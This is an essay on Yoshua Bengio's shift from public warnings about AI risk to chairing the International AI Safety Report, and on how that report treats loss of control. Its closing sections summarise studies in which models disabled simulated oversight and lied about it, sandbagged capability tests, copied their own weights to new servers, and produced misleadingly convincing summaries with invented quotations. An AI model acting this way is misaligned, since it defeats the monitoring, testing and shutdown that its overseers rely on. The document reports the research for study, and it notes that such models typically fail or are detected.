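# Yoshua Bengio's move from public warnings about AI to building AI safety institutions

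## Bengio and AI safety before 2023

Yoshua Bengio (born 1964) is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 he began to warn publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Since then he has chaired the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a scientific review that grew out of a summit of governments. He has also founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, and become co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The question is whether his work leading these institutions did more lasting good for the standing of AI safety than press attention did. Any answer has to start from Bengio's high standing when he changed his mind and the field's low standing at the time.

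### Bengio's career and rank

Bengio began research in 1986, took his doctorate at McGill University in 1991 and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. He studied neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. A network learns by adjusting the weights until, for example, it correctly labels a photograph of a cat. For years most computer scientists thought little of the idea. By the early 2000s Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were among a small group still committed to it, according to *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*, from Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. Neural networks then succeeded with faster chips and larger datasets, and in March 2019 the three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

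The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, highlighted three of Bengio's contributions. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with statistical models of sequences, a method used in a system for reading handwritten cheques. In 2000 he published a language model that represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. His group later added a form of attention, which lets a program give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing. With his student Ian Goodfellow, he developed generative adversarial networks, which can create original images. Attention became one of the main components of chatbots, so the systems that alarmed Bengio in 2023 were based partly on his own group's research.

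He is also the most cited computer scientist in the world. In October 2025, Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) announced that his work had passed a million citations on Google Scholar. That total should be discounted somewhat, though nobody disputes that he ranks at or near the top. In Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*, Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, called Bengio's record outstanding but raw citation counts "crude metrics". Other databases give lower totals, and machine learning as a whole has grown greatly, with eight of the ten most cited papers of this century coming from the field.

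Bengio's Turing Award for work on neural networks can make it harder for colleagues to reject the topic of AI danger unread, partly because researchers judge work by the name attached to it. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper written by a Nobel laureate and an unknown junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior colleague's. The effect may be weaker for Bengio, because the experiment used a laureate's research paper, whereas his warnings went beyond the work that won him the award. His eminence also doesn't settle the argument, since LeCun, who shares the award, has publicly dismissed the fear of extinction.

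Ministers have even more reason to rely on a scientist's rank, since few of them can judge a technical dispute themselves. British officials advertised Bengio's. When the UK set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models in 2023, The Independent reported that a "Turing Prize Laureate" was joining its advisory board, alongside the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. When the UK government commissioned the Report, its *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) introduced Bengio, the chair, as "a Turing Award-winning AI academic". *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), from the British public research funding agency ARIA, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* also mention the prize.

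A procurement notice is better evidence of Bengio's influence than press officers' routine lists of prizes, because officials had to give reasons in it. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) records that Bengio was "a direct Ministerial Appointment" and that the department gave his institute, Mila, a £720,000 contract for the Report's next edition without a competition. The department argued that the writers had to answer to Bengio and that only a contract through Mila would ensure that they did. Few academics have that much influence with a foreign government, but the notice also shows how closely the project was tied to one person.

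### The field in 2022

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI. One of its main problems is misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant to earn high satisfaction scores, and the assistant learns to promise refunds that the company does not offer. The scores rise, but the assistant is not providing the good service the company wanted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

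Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines, so that switching off the originals no longer stops it. The refund-promising assistant is misaligned but still under control, because the company can notice the fault and retrain it. Russell worries that misalignment in a sufficiently capable system could lead to loss of control. Almost any task gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice or consciousness, because it cannot finish the task once it is off.

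Perhaps 400 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety in 2022, about 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy. This rough estimate comes from counting the staff of known AI safety groups, so it leaves out university researchers who worked on related questions under other labels.

Money for AI safety came from very few people. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* identifies Open Philanthropy as probably the largest funder, giving about $46 million in 2023. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was next, and it depends mostly on the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund was briefly a third big source, giving an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. It closed after its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and grantees had to return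 many of the later donations.

These sums cover work on the dangers of very advanced AI. They exclude most university research on making AI systems robust or transparent, which may have been worth a similar amount. They also exclude AI companies' own safety teams, which cost very roughly $32 million a year. So the independent groups that worried about catastrophe depended on two or three rich men, but safety research in the broad sense depended on them less.

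Other researchers disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, made an often-repeated comparison between fears about superhuman AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The best measure of opinion just before ChatGPT's release is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a small research group, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5%, but 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

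The survey answers about Russell's argument are more telling. Of the respondents shown the argument, 58% said the problem it raised was very important or among the most important in the field. But 40% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27% said it was more valuable. "Premature" therefore seems a closer summary of the majority view than "speculative", which is slightly unfair. The figures deserve some caution, since only 17% of those contacted replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to do so. Each respondent also saw only some of the questions.

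*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes Bengio's reaction to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he read before its publication in 2019. He understood its argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. It also seemed hard to design safeguards for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad that some people studied safety and was content to leave the work to them. He took part in AI ethics, helping to start the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and leading an international working group from 2020 to 2022, but his concerns there were discrimination and autonomous weapons.

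OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, and by the spring he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In May 2023, a BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told anyone that. He had spoken of how hard it is, emotionally, for people who have built their careers on the idea of doing good. That year, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

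Bengio gave this account from memory in 2023, and people often remember changing their minds as a neater process than it was. But his account matches the survey well. It also bears on his influence, because colleagues who thought safety work was premature were now hearing from someone who had once agreed with them, for the same reasons, and who had a professional interest in continuing to agree.

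### Standing and durability

Standing means how far people accept AI safety as a serious field, and it can be judged in four ways. The first is researchers' opinion, as measured in surveys like the one above. The second is whether governments or international organisations have created public bodies to study or test for severe AI risks. The third is the field's budgets, grants and jobs. The fourth is whether the law obliges developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to assess or reduce such risks.

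In 2022, no law in force dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes only around the November 2023 summit. Opinion among researchers, however, was already changing. AI Impacts found that the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and Bengio's public statements played no part in that rise. If the share rose again after 2023, part of the increase may be a continuation of the earlier trend.

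A gain is durable if it survives a fall in press attention, a change of government, or the departure of the person who won it. A new institute that loses its staff once ministers move on to another subject was not a durable gain. The FTX money was not durable either, since it vanished with its donor within a year. The changes of government in London in 2024 and in Washington in 2025 test the durability of the public bodies. Bengio has not left, and the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio* still lists him in 2026 as co-president of LawZero and co-chair of the UN panel. Evidence about whether the gains would survive his departure can therefore only be indirect, such as whether other people could take over his work and whether funders would stay without him.

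### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** He and Hinton headed the signatories of a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **July 2023:** He testified before the US Senate.
- **2 November 2023:** The UK government announced, at the Bletchley Park summit, that he would chair the Report.
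- **May 2024:** He and his co-authors delivered an interim edition of the Report.
- **7 August 2024:** ARIA announced him as scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a British research programme.
- **January 2025:** The first full edition of the Report came out.
- **April 2025:** The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology disclosed a 12-month extension of his term as chair.
- **June 2025:** He launched LawZero.
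- **February 2026:** The second full edition of the Report came out, and the UN General Assembly appointed him and 39 others to its scientific panel on AI.
- **March 2026:** He became co-chair of the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate.
- **September 2026:** Leaders and officials from 20 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that AI must remain under human control; the United States and China did not sign.

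### Four rival answers

People who credit public warning argue that the letters and testimony of 2023 mattered most, because they made catastrophic risk a respectable subject for politicians and other scientists, and everything Bengio built afterwards depended on that. People who credit the institutions argue that alarm fades, while a recurring scientific assessment, a laboratory and a UN panel keep people, money and official attention on the problem after reporters have left. Bengio may also have mattered less than either group supposes, and the most important causes may have been the release of ChatGPT, the behaviour of later AI systems, and the officials, company researchers and other scientists who would have acted without him. Others object to relying on him at all, because institutions that owe so much to one man's name may lose their authority when he leaves, or if he turns out to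 be wrong.

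## The case for public warning: the letters and testimony of 2023

Bengio's public warnings in 2023 consisted mainly of two open letters and an appearance before the US Senate. None of the three achieved its aim. Some people argue that they still mattered because they alarmed governments, which led to a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the Report that Bengio went on to chair.

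### The pause letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In the longer term, the letter called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other measures.

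The Future of Life Institute lists Bengio first among the letter's prominent signatories, just above Stuart Russell. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March. More than 30,000 people signed within six months, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

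In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a blog post from April 2023, Bengio called the hope of persuading the companies to slow down "slim". He had signed the letter to alert the public and to put the issue on "more radar screens". He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because less cautious firms had gained a commercial advantage since ChatGPT.

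The missing pause is therefore weak evidence against the letter, and a fairer test is whether the attention it drew had any effect. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what had happened since March: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing widespread worry. But the list shows only that these things came after the letter. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT had put AI on front pages before the letter.

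### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no call for a pause, a law or funding, so people who disagreed about a six-month halt could sign it, and many did.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Bengio and Hinton first. The heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed the statement. So did Russell, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not sign it.

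According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert would know that others were worried, and that those others knew they were not alone. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 suggests a gap between private and public views. Nearly half of the machine learning researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, yet few said so in public. A junior researcher who raised extinction alone might look foolish. After May 2023 the same researcher could point to three Turing Award winners and three chief executives who had signed the statement. This is probably the best argument that the statement had an effect inside the field, since it could do so without persuading anyone of anything new.

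### The Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Russell and Amodei, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said he wanted to use the session "to write real, enforceable laws".

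In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told the senators that human-level AI, meaning AI comparable to or better than people at most cognitive tasks, could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He worried most about it arriving within five years, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to prepare. He added that Hinton and LeCun now had similar expectations. If he reported LeCun's view correctly, he and LeCun disagreed less about when such systems would arrive than about how hard they would be to control.

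Bengio described three ways AI could do great harm. A malicious user could have it help design a biological weapon or a computer virus. A well-meaning user could trust a system with a hidden flaw, such as military software that gives officers bad advice during a nuclear crisis. Or people could lose control of a system that resists being switched off. He thought governments could reduce the danger by acting on who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He noted that an AI that controls weapons can do much more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

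His proposals went well beyond those in the pause letter. He wanted licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing AI with dangerous capabilities. He argued for stricter scrutiny than governments apply to drugs, transport or nuclear power. He also wanted a worldwide treaty with a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and investment comparable to that in the space programme. He cited Britain's AI taskforce as an example of a government making a start. He proposed that a network of secure laboratories in several countries, ideally nonprofit and independent of governments, research defences against rogue AI. Two years later, he founded a nonprofit laboratory himself.

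Congress passed no such law in the months that followed. On 6 December Bengio submitted *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to another Senate meeting, a forum on risk, alignment and "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Senators were by then willing to discuss the subject under that name, so it had gained some standing, but only as a topic of discussion.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

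Bengio's warnings carried extra weight because he had changed sides. In August 2023 he explained that his own research had contributed to his alarm. He thought language models lacked deliberate reasoning, and for more than two years he had been working on a way to train large networks that might supply it. GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, apparently without a fundamental change in design. Both his research and GPT-4's progress gave him reason to think the gap might close soon. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

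Bengio did not present himself as certain. In June he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In August he warned that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his judgement, just as they affected the judgement of the colleagues who disagreed with him.

He later gave a harsher and simpler account in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing whatever allowed him to keep doing the work he loved, and that he changed when ChatGPT was released and he felt he had no choice.

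Bengio's 2023 writing shows a slower change than his 2026 letter describes. In the April post he said that the likely danger came from people misusing AI, maliciously or carelessly. He distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk by "long-termists", who give great weight to the far future, and called harm to people alive today "much more tangible". A month later he signed the statement on extinction, and in July he told senators that loss of control could become possible within a few years. The 2023 posts are the better guide to the timing, because Bengio wrote the 2026 letter to persuade researchers to leave their companies, and a story of sudden conversion suits that purpose. The letter may well be more accurate about his motives, since people often find it easier to admit such things after some years. He had already conceded in 2023 that he had been "looking the other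 way".

Bengio's story is awkward for the case for public warning, since Russell's book had not moved him and a working machine did.

### Whether warnings change opinion

Survey experiments suggest that warnings raise concern, though not enough to get most people to act. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-designed of these, three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to the harm it already does, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risk but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher. This weakens a common complaint about the extinction statement, that talk of doomsday distracts people from problems like discrimination and disinformation.

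But people who are concerned about a risk may not press for political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages about AI were most likely to mobilise 1,063 respondents. Messages about risks to jobs and to children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is compatible with growing concern about extinction, since people can become more worried about it and still rank it below many other worries. The findings suggest that a campaign for mass support would have chosen a different sentence from the one Bengio signed.

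Neither study isolates the effect of a famous scientist's name, which was Bengio's main contribution. The peer-review experiment by Huber and colleagues comes closest, but it tested how scientists judge a paper. There is also reason to doubt that the letters created public worry. The Center for AI Safety's own press release cites a poll, taken before the statement appeared, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

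The letters therefore probably had a modest effect on public opinion. The summit, however, depended on a few people in one government, and the best evidence of whether the letters influenced them is what they said.

### From the statement to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts" that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October. He called the most extreme risks unlikely and acknowledged that some experts thought they would never happen. But he said that when so many of AI's biggest developers gave such warnings, leaders had "a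 responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street in May 2023, asked why they had signed a "worrying declaration" comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to the summit. But TIME also dates the meeting to about three weeks before a speech he gave in mid-June, and so roughly a week before the statement came out. Perhaps Sunak had heard about the statement in advance, or perhaps TIME's two unnamed sources combined separate conversations. If the sources were right about the invitation, Sunak was planning a summit before the statement made any headlines.

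TIME dates Britain's AI taskforce, which the government had given £100 million, to the month before the Downing Street meeting. The pause letter came early enough to have plausibly influenced both the taskforce and the summit, but this influence is undocumented. Neither the June announcement nor Sunak's two main speeches on the summit mention the letter.

Sunak had other reasons. The June announcement mentions that G7 leaders had agreed in Hiroshima in May to take a shared approach to AI. It also says that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act faster, and that the American technology company Palantir had picked London for its European AI headquarters. Fortune (2023) called the summit part of an effort to put Britain "at the vanguard of AI". Just before it opened, ITPro Today reported that Britain was struggling for relevance after Brexit, and that the push for regulation was seen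 at home as a way to improve the image of an unpopular prime minister with an election approaching.

These motives explain why Sunak wanted to host a summit on AI, but they explain less well why he chose danger as its subject. A prime minister courting investors could have held a conference on growth. By mid-October, officials had drafted a communiqué, which Fortune saw, warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak himself linked leadership and safety in his June speech, telling a technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". The most likely explanation is that he wanted Britain to lead in some field and the warnings helped him choose AI safety.

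It is unclear how much of this was due to Bengio. Sunak's argument in October relied on the people building the technology, and a chief executive's warning about his own product is striking. Without Bengio, the statement would still have had the signatures of Hinton and the heads of the three leading laboratories. His name may have encouraged other scientists to sign, but there is no record of whether it did.

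The connection between the summit and the Report is much firmer. In his October speech, Sunak proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to write a report on the state of AI science. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that the countries present had agreed to nominate experts and that Bengio would be the chair. He introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a "godfather of AI" and did not mention his letters or testimony. But LeCun has the same award and nickname, and he would have been an odd choice to lead a report on risks he had publicly dismissed, so the warnings probably helped make Bengio the natural candidate.

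### What remains when the alarm fades

The standard objection to relying on public alarm is that it fades. Anthony Downs, an American economist, explained why in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on what he called the "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event makes people alarmed, but also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. They gradually learn how much money a solution would take and that many of them would have to give up benefits they enjoy. Some then get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and public attention shifts to another issue.

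Downs thought this was most likely to happen when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, when its causes also benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it is not exciting to follow. Catastrophic AI risk in 2023 clearly met the first two conditions. The danger was still mostly hypothetical, and chatbots were useful to millions of people and profitable for their makers' suppliers and investors. It did not fit the third well, because every new model gave reporters something to write about.

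In July Bengio had asked for licences, audits and bans, but in October Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The pause letter also gained few signatures after September 2023, when it had more than 30,000. The institute's page now shows 31,810, although a call for a six-month pause naturally goes out of date. The same page lists 134,015 signatures for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a far stronger demand, so attention to AI risk has not simply risen and then fallen.

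Downs's essay also gives the best reply to the objection. He observed that agencies and programmes created during a burst of public interest usually outlive it, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than it did before. Britain's taskforce fits this description. In November 2023, ministers put it "on a permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its £100 million, about $127 million, was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave in 2023, although this was not a yearly budget. By January 2025, TIME reported, the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three leading models before their release. It had also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it was still operating under the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's.

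However, the result was weaker than the letters had demanded. The pause letter called for regulators with real powers, whereas the institute depended on the companies' consent. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused, and the officials settled for testing the models through a chat interface. The institute often kept its findings private, and TIME concluded that it had yet to prove that its tests made AI systems safer.

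To have an effect, a public warning also needs someone ready to act on it. In London, officials already had a taskforce to expand and a climate panel to use as a model when Sunak started quoting the statement. In Washington, senators heard from Bengio in person, but Congress passed no law, and the American institute started with about a tenth of the budget of its British counterpart.

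## The case for scientific assessment: the International AI Safety Report

In July 2023 Bengio asked senators for licences, audits and criminal penalties. Four months later he took charge of the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policies. People who credit his institutions more than his warnings think the Report was more useful than those requests. They argue that governments that disagree about what to do may still accept one account of what scientists know, and that a risk is harder to dismiss when it appears in such an account every year than when it appears in an open letter.

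### How the Report is made

At the Bletchley Park summit, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. It also provided a secretariat, based in its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), to organise meetings and collate comments. Officials intended this arrangement to last only until the countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". The institute was still running the secretariat, with Mila, when the second edition came out in February 2026.

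The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the Report's scope, on who writes it and on its wording. Writers must say where experts agree and present disagreements objectively. They may cite only "high-quality" sources, but these need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast for that. Officials drew up these rules for the interim report and the first full one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition:

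1. The writing team, which has more than 30 members, drafts the text under Bengio, two lead writers and the leaders of the chapters.
2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to the senior advisers (24 prominent researchers, including Hinton and Russell) and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
4. Bengio and the writers consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

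More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who provide "technical feedback only". Under the 2024 rules, Bengio tries to bring them to agreement and decides the matter himself if he fails. Members who still disagree can have their views printed in the Report. According to the UK government's notice listing the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, all members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

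Companies have gained a limited role in the reports. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although they had made most of the recent advances in AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts of the first full report, and OpenAI was among the reviewers of the second.

The Report is barred from making policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support it. Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, said at the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the Report is meant to offer a "ground truth" and is deliberately written not to tell governments what to do, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*.

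### The climate panel's design

When it published the rules, the UK government said they drew on best practice at bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments. But the rules leave out the IPCC's best-known feature, approval by governments.

An IPCC report goes through three rounds of review: first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023). Delegates then approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer underlying chapters without line-by-line discussion (IPCC, 2024). The whole process involves 195 member states and typically takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Carnegie Endowment for International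 Peace, 2024).

*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) argues that approving the summaries makes governments active participants and creates "ownership" of the text. A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence as alarmist if the ministry's own delegate agreed to it. But delegates can also weaken the text. In March 2023 they spent a week arguing over one summary, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia softened its message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

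Bengio's Report makes the opposite trade-off. No government can delete a sentence from it, and the interim report took only six months, but governments have little commitment to the text. The United States could decline to back the 2026 edition without going back on anything it had approved. The speed was probably worth it. If the Bletchley countries had copied the IPCC, their first report would have been due in late 2028 at the earliest and would have described AI systems that nobody used any more.

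### The editions

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was first published as an interim report in May 2024. Its 75 contributors presented it at a summit in Seoul. They agreed on little about the future. Some experts thought AI progress would most likely slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, with 96 contributors, followed on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris. It divides the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and "systemic" risks, such as job losses. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, but OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before the report was published, so Bengio added a note about them. He wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved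 a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

Two Key Updates came out before the next edition. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, had more than 100 contributors and covered evidence published before December 2025. By then AI agents, which act with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. But testing models before release had become harder because models could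 more often distinguish tests from real use.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is organised around what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Several companies faced the same choice in 2025, when their tests neither established nor ruled out that new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies released the models with extra safeguards.

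The dilemma is also one reason why the second edition, published a year after the first, covers less. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is thinnest there and careful analysis most useful, and to avoid duplicating the work of the UN Panel, which has a broader remit. It therefore leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and it no longer has separate sections on market concentration or on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. In 2024 Bengio had wanted the next report to cover the environment and the global "AI Divide" in more detail, and the first full edition gave each its own section.

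The second edition still covers AI's effect on jobs, although this is hardly a frontier risk in the same sense as loss of control. It also has a section on human autonomy, which covers people's growing reliance on chatbots. What counts as an "emerging risk" therefore depends partly on the chair's judgement.

### Loss of control in three editions

The passages on loss of control are a good test of the Report because no subject in it divides experts more, and Bengio had already publicly taken a side on it.

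The 2024 report called the plausibility of such scenarios "highly contentious" and used the phrase twice more in the same section. It judged the risk from existing systems to be negligible, but there was little evidence about future ones. Mathematical models suggested, as Russell had argued, that many AI agents would resist being switched off. But most of this research assumed that an agent's goal was chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. In a few case studies, AI systems had learned to mislead people because it helped them reach a goal.

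The International AI Safety Report also cited the 2023 statement on extinction, which Bengio had signed, but gave it little weight, noting that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research". Bengio had final say over that passage and kept it, which is some evidence that he did not use the Report to repeat his own warnings.

In the January 2025 edition, the summary of the section on loss of control says that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". The 2024 edition said that some experts considered loss of control a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. In the 2025 edition, the same sentence says "modest-likelihood". The change was probably deliberate, since the report had so many reviewers.

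The 2025 report also divided the question into two parts: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, and whether they would use those capabilities. It listed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and hacking, and cited some new evidence about them. An outside group that tested OpenAI's o1 reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", or achieving goals by evading human oversight. In another study, people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system. Training the system on their ratings made its summaries more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations. Still, experts agreed that no existing system was capable enough to pose a meaningful risk of loss of control.

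The 2026 report added a third condition, that people must deploy the system somewhere it can do damage. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to escape, but an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new machines or copy its own weights to them.

Most of the new evidence in 2026 came from laboratory experiments. Models instructed to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false accounts of what they had done when researchers confronted them. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. The International AI Safety Report also cited measurements on sets of test tasks showing that the length of tasks agents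 could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The International AI Safety Report interpreted these results cautiously. An instruction to succeed at all costs invites bad behaviour, and the report noted that models behaving in these ways "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". It concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not operate alone for long enough to escape control. It also repeated, almost unchanged, the 2025 edition's warning to policymakers that the risk's "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

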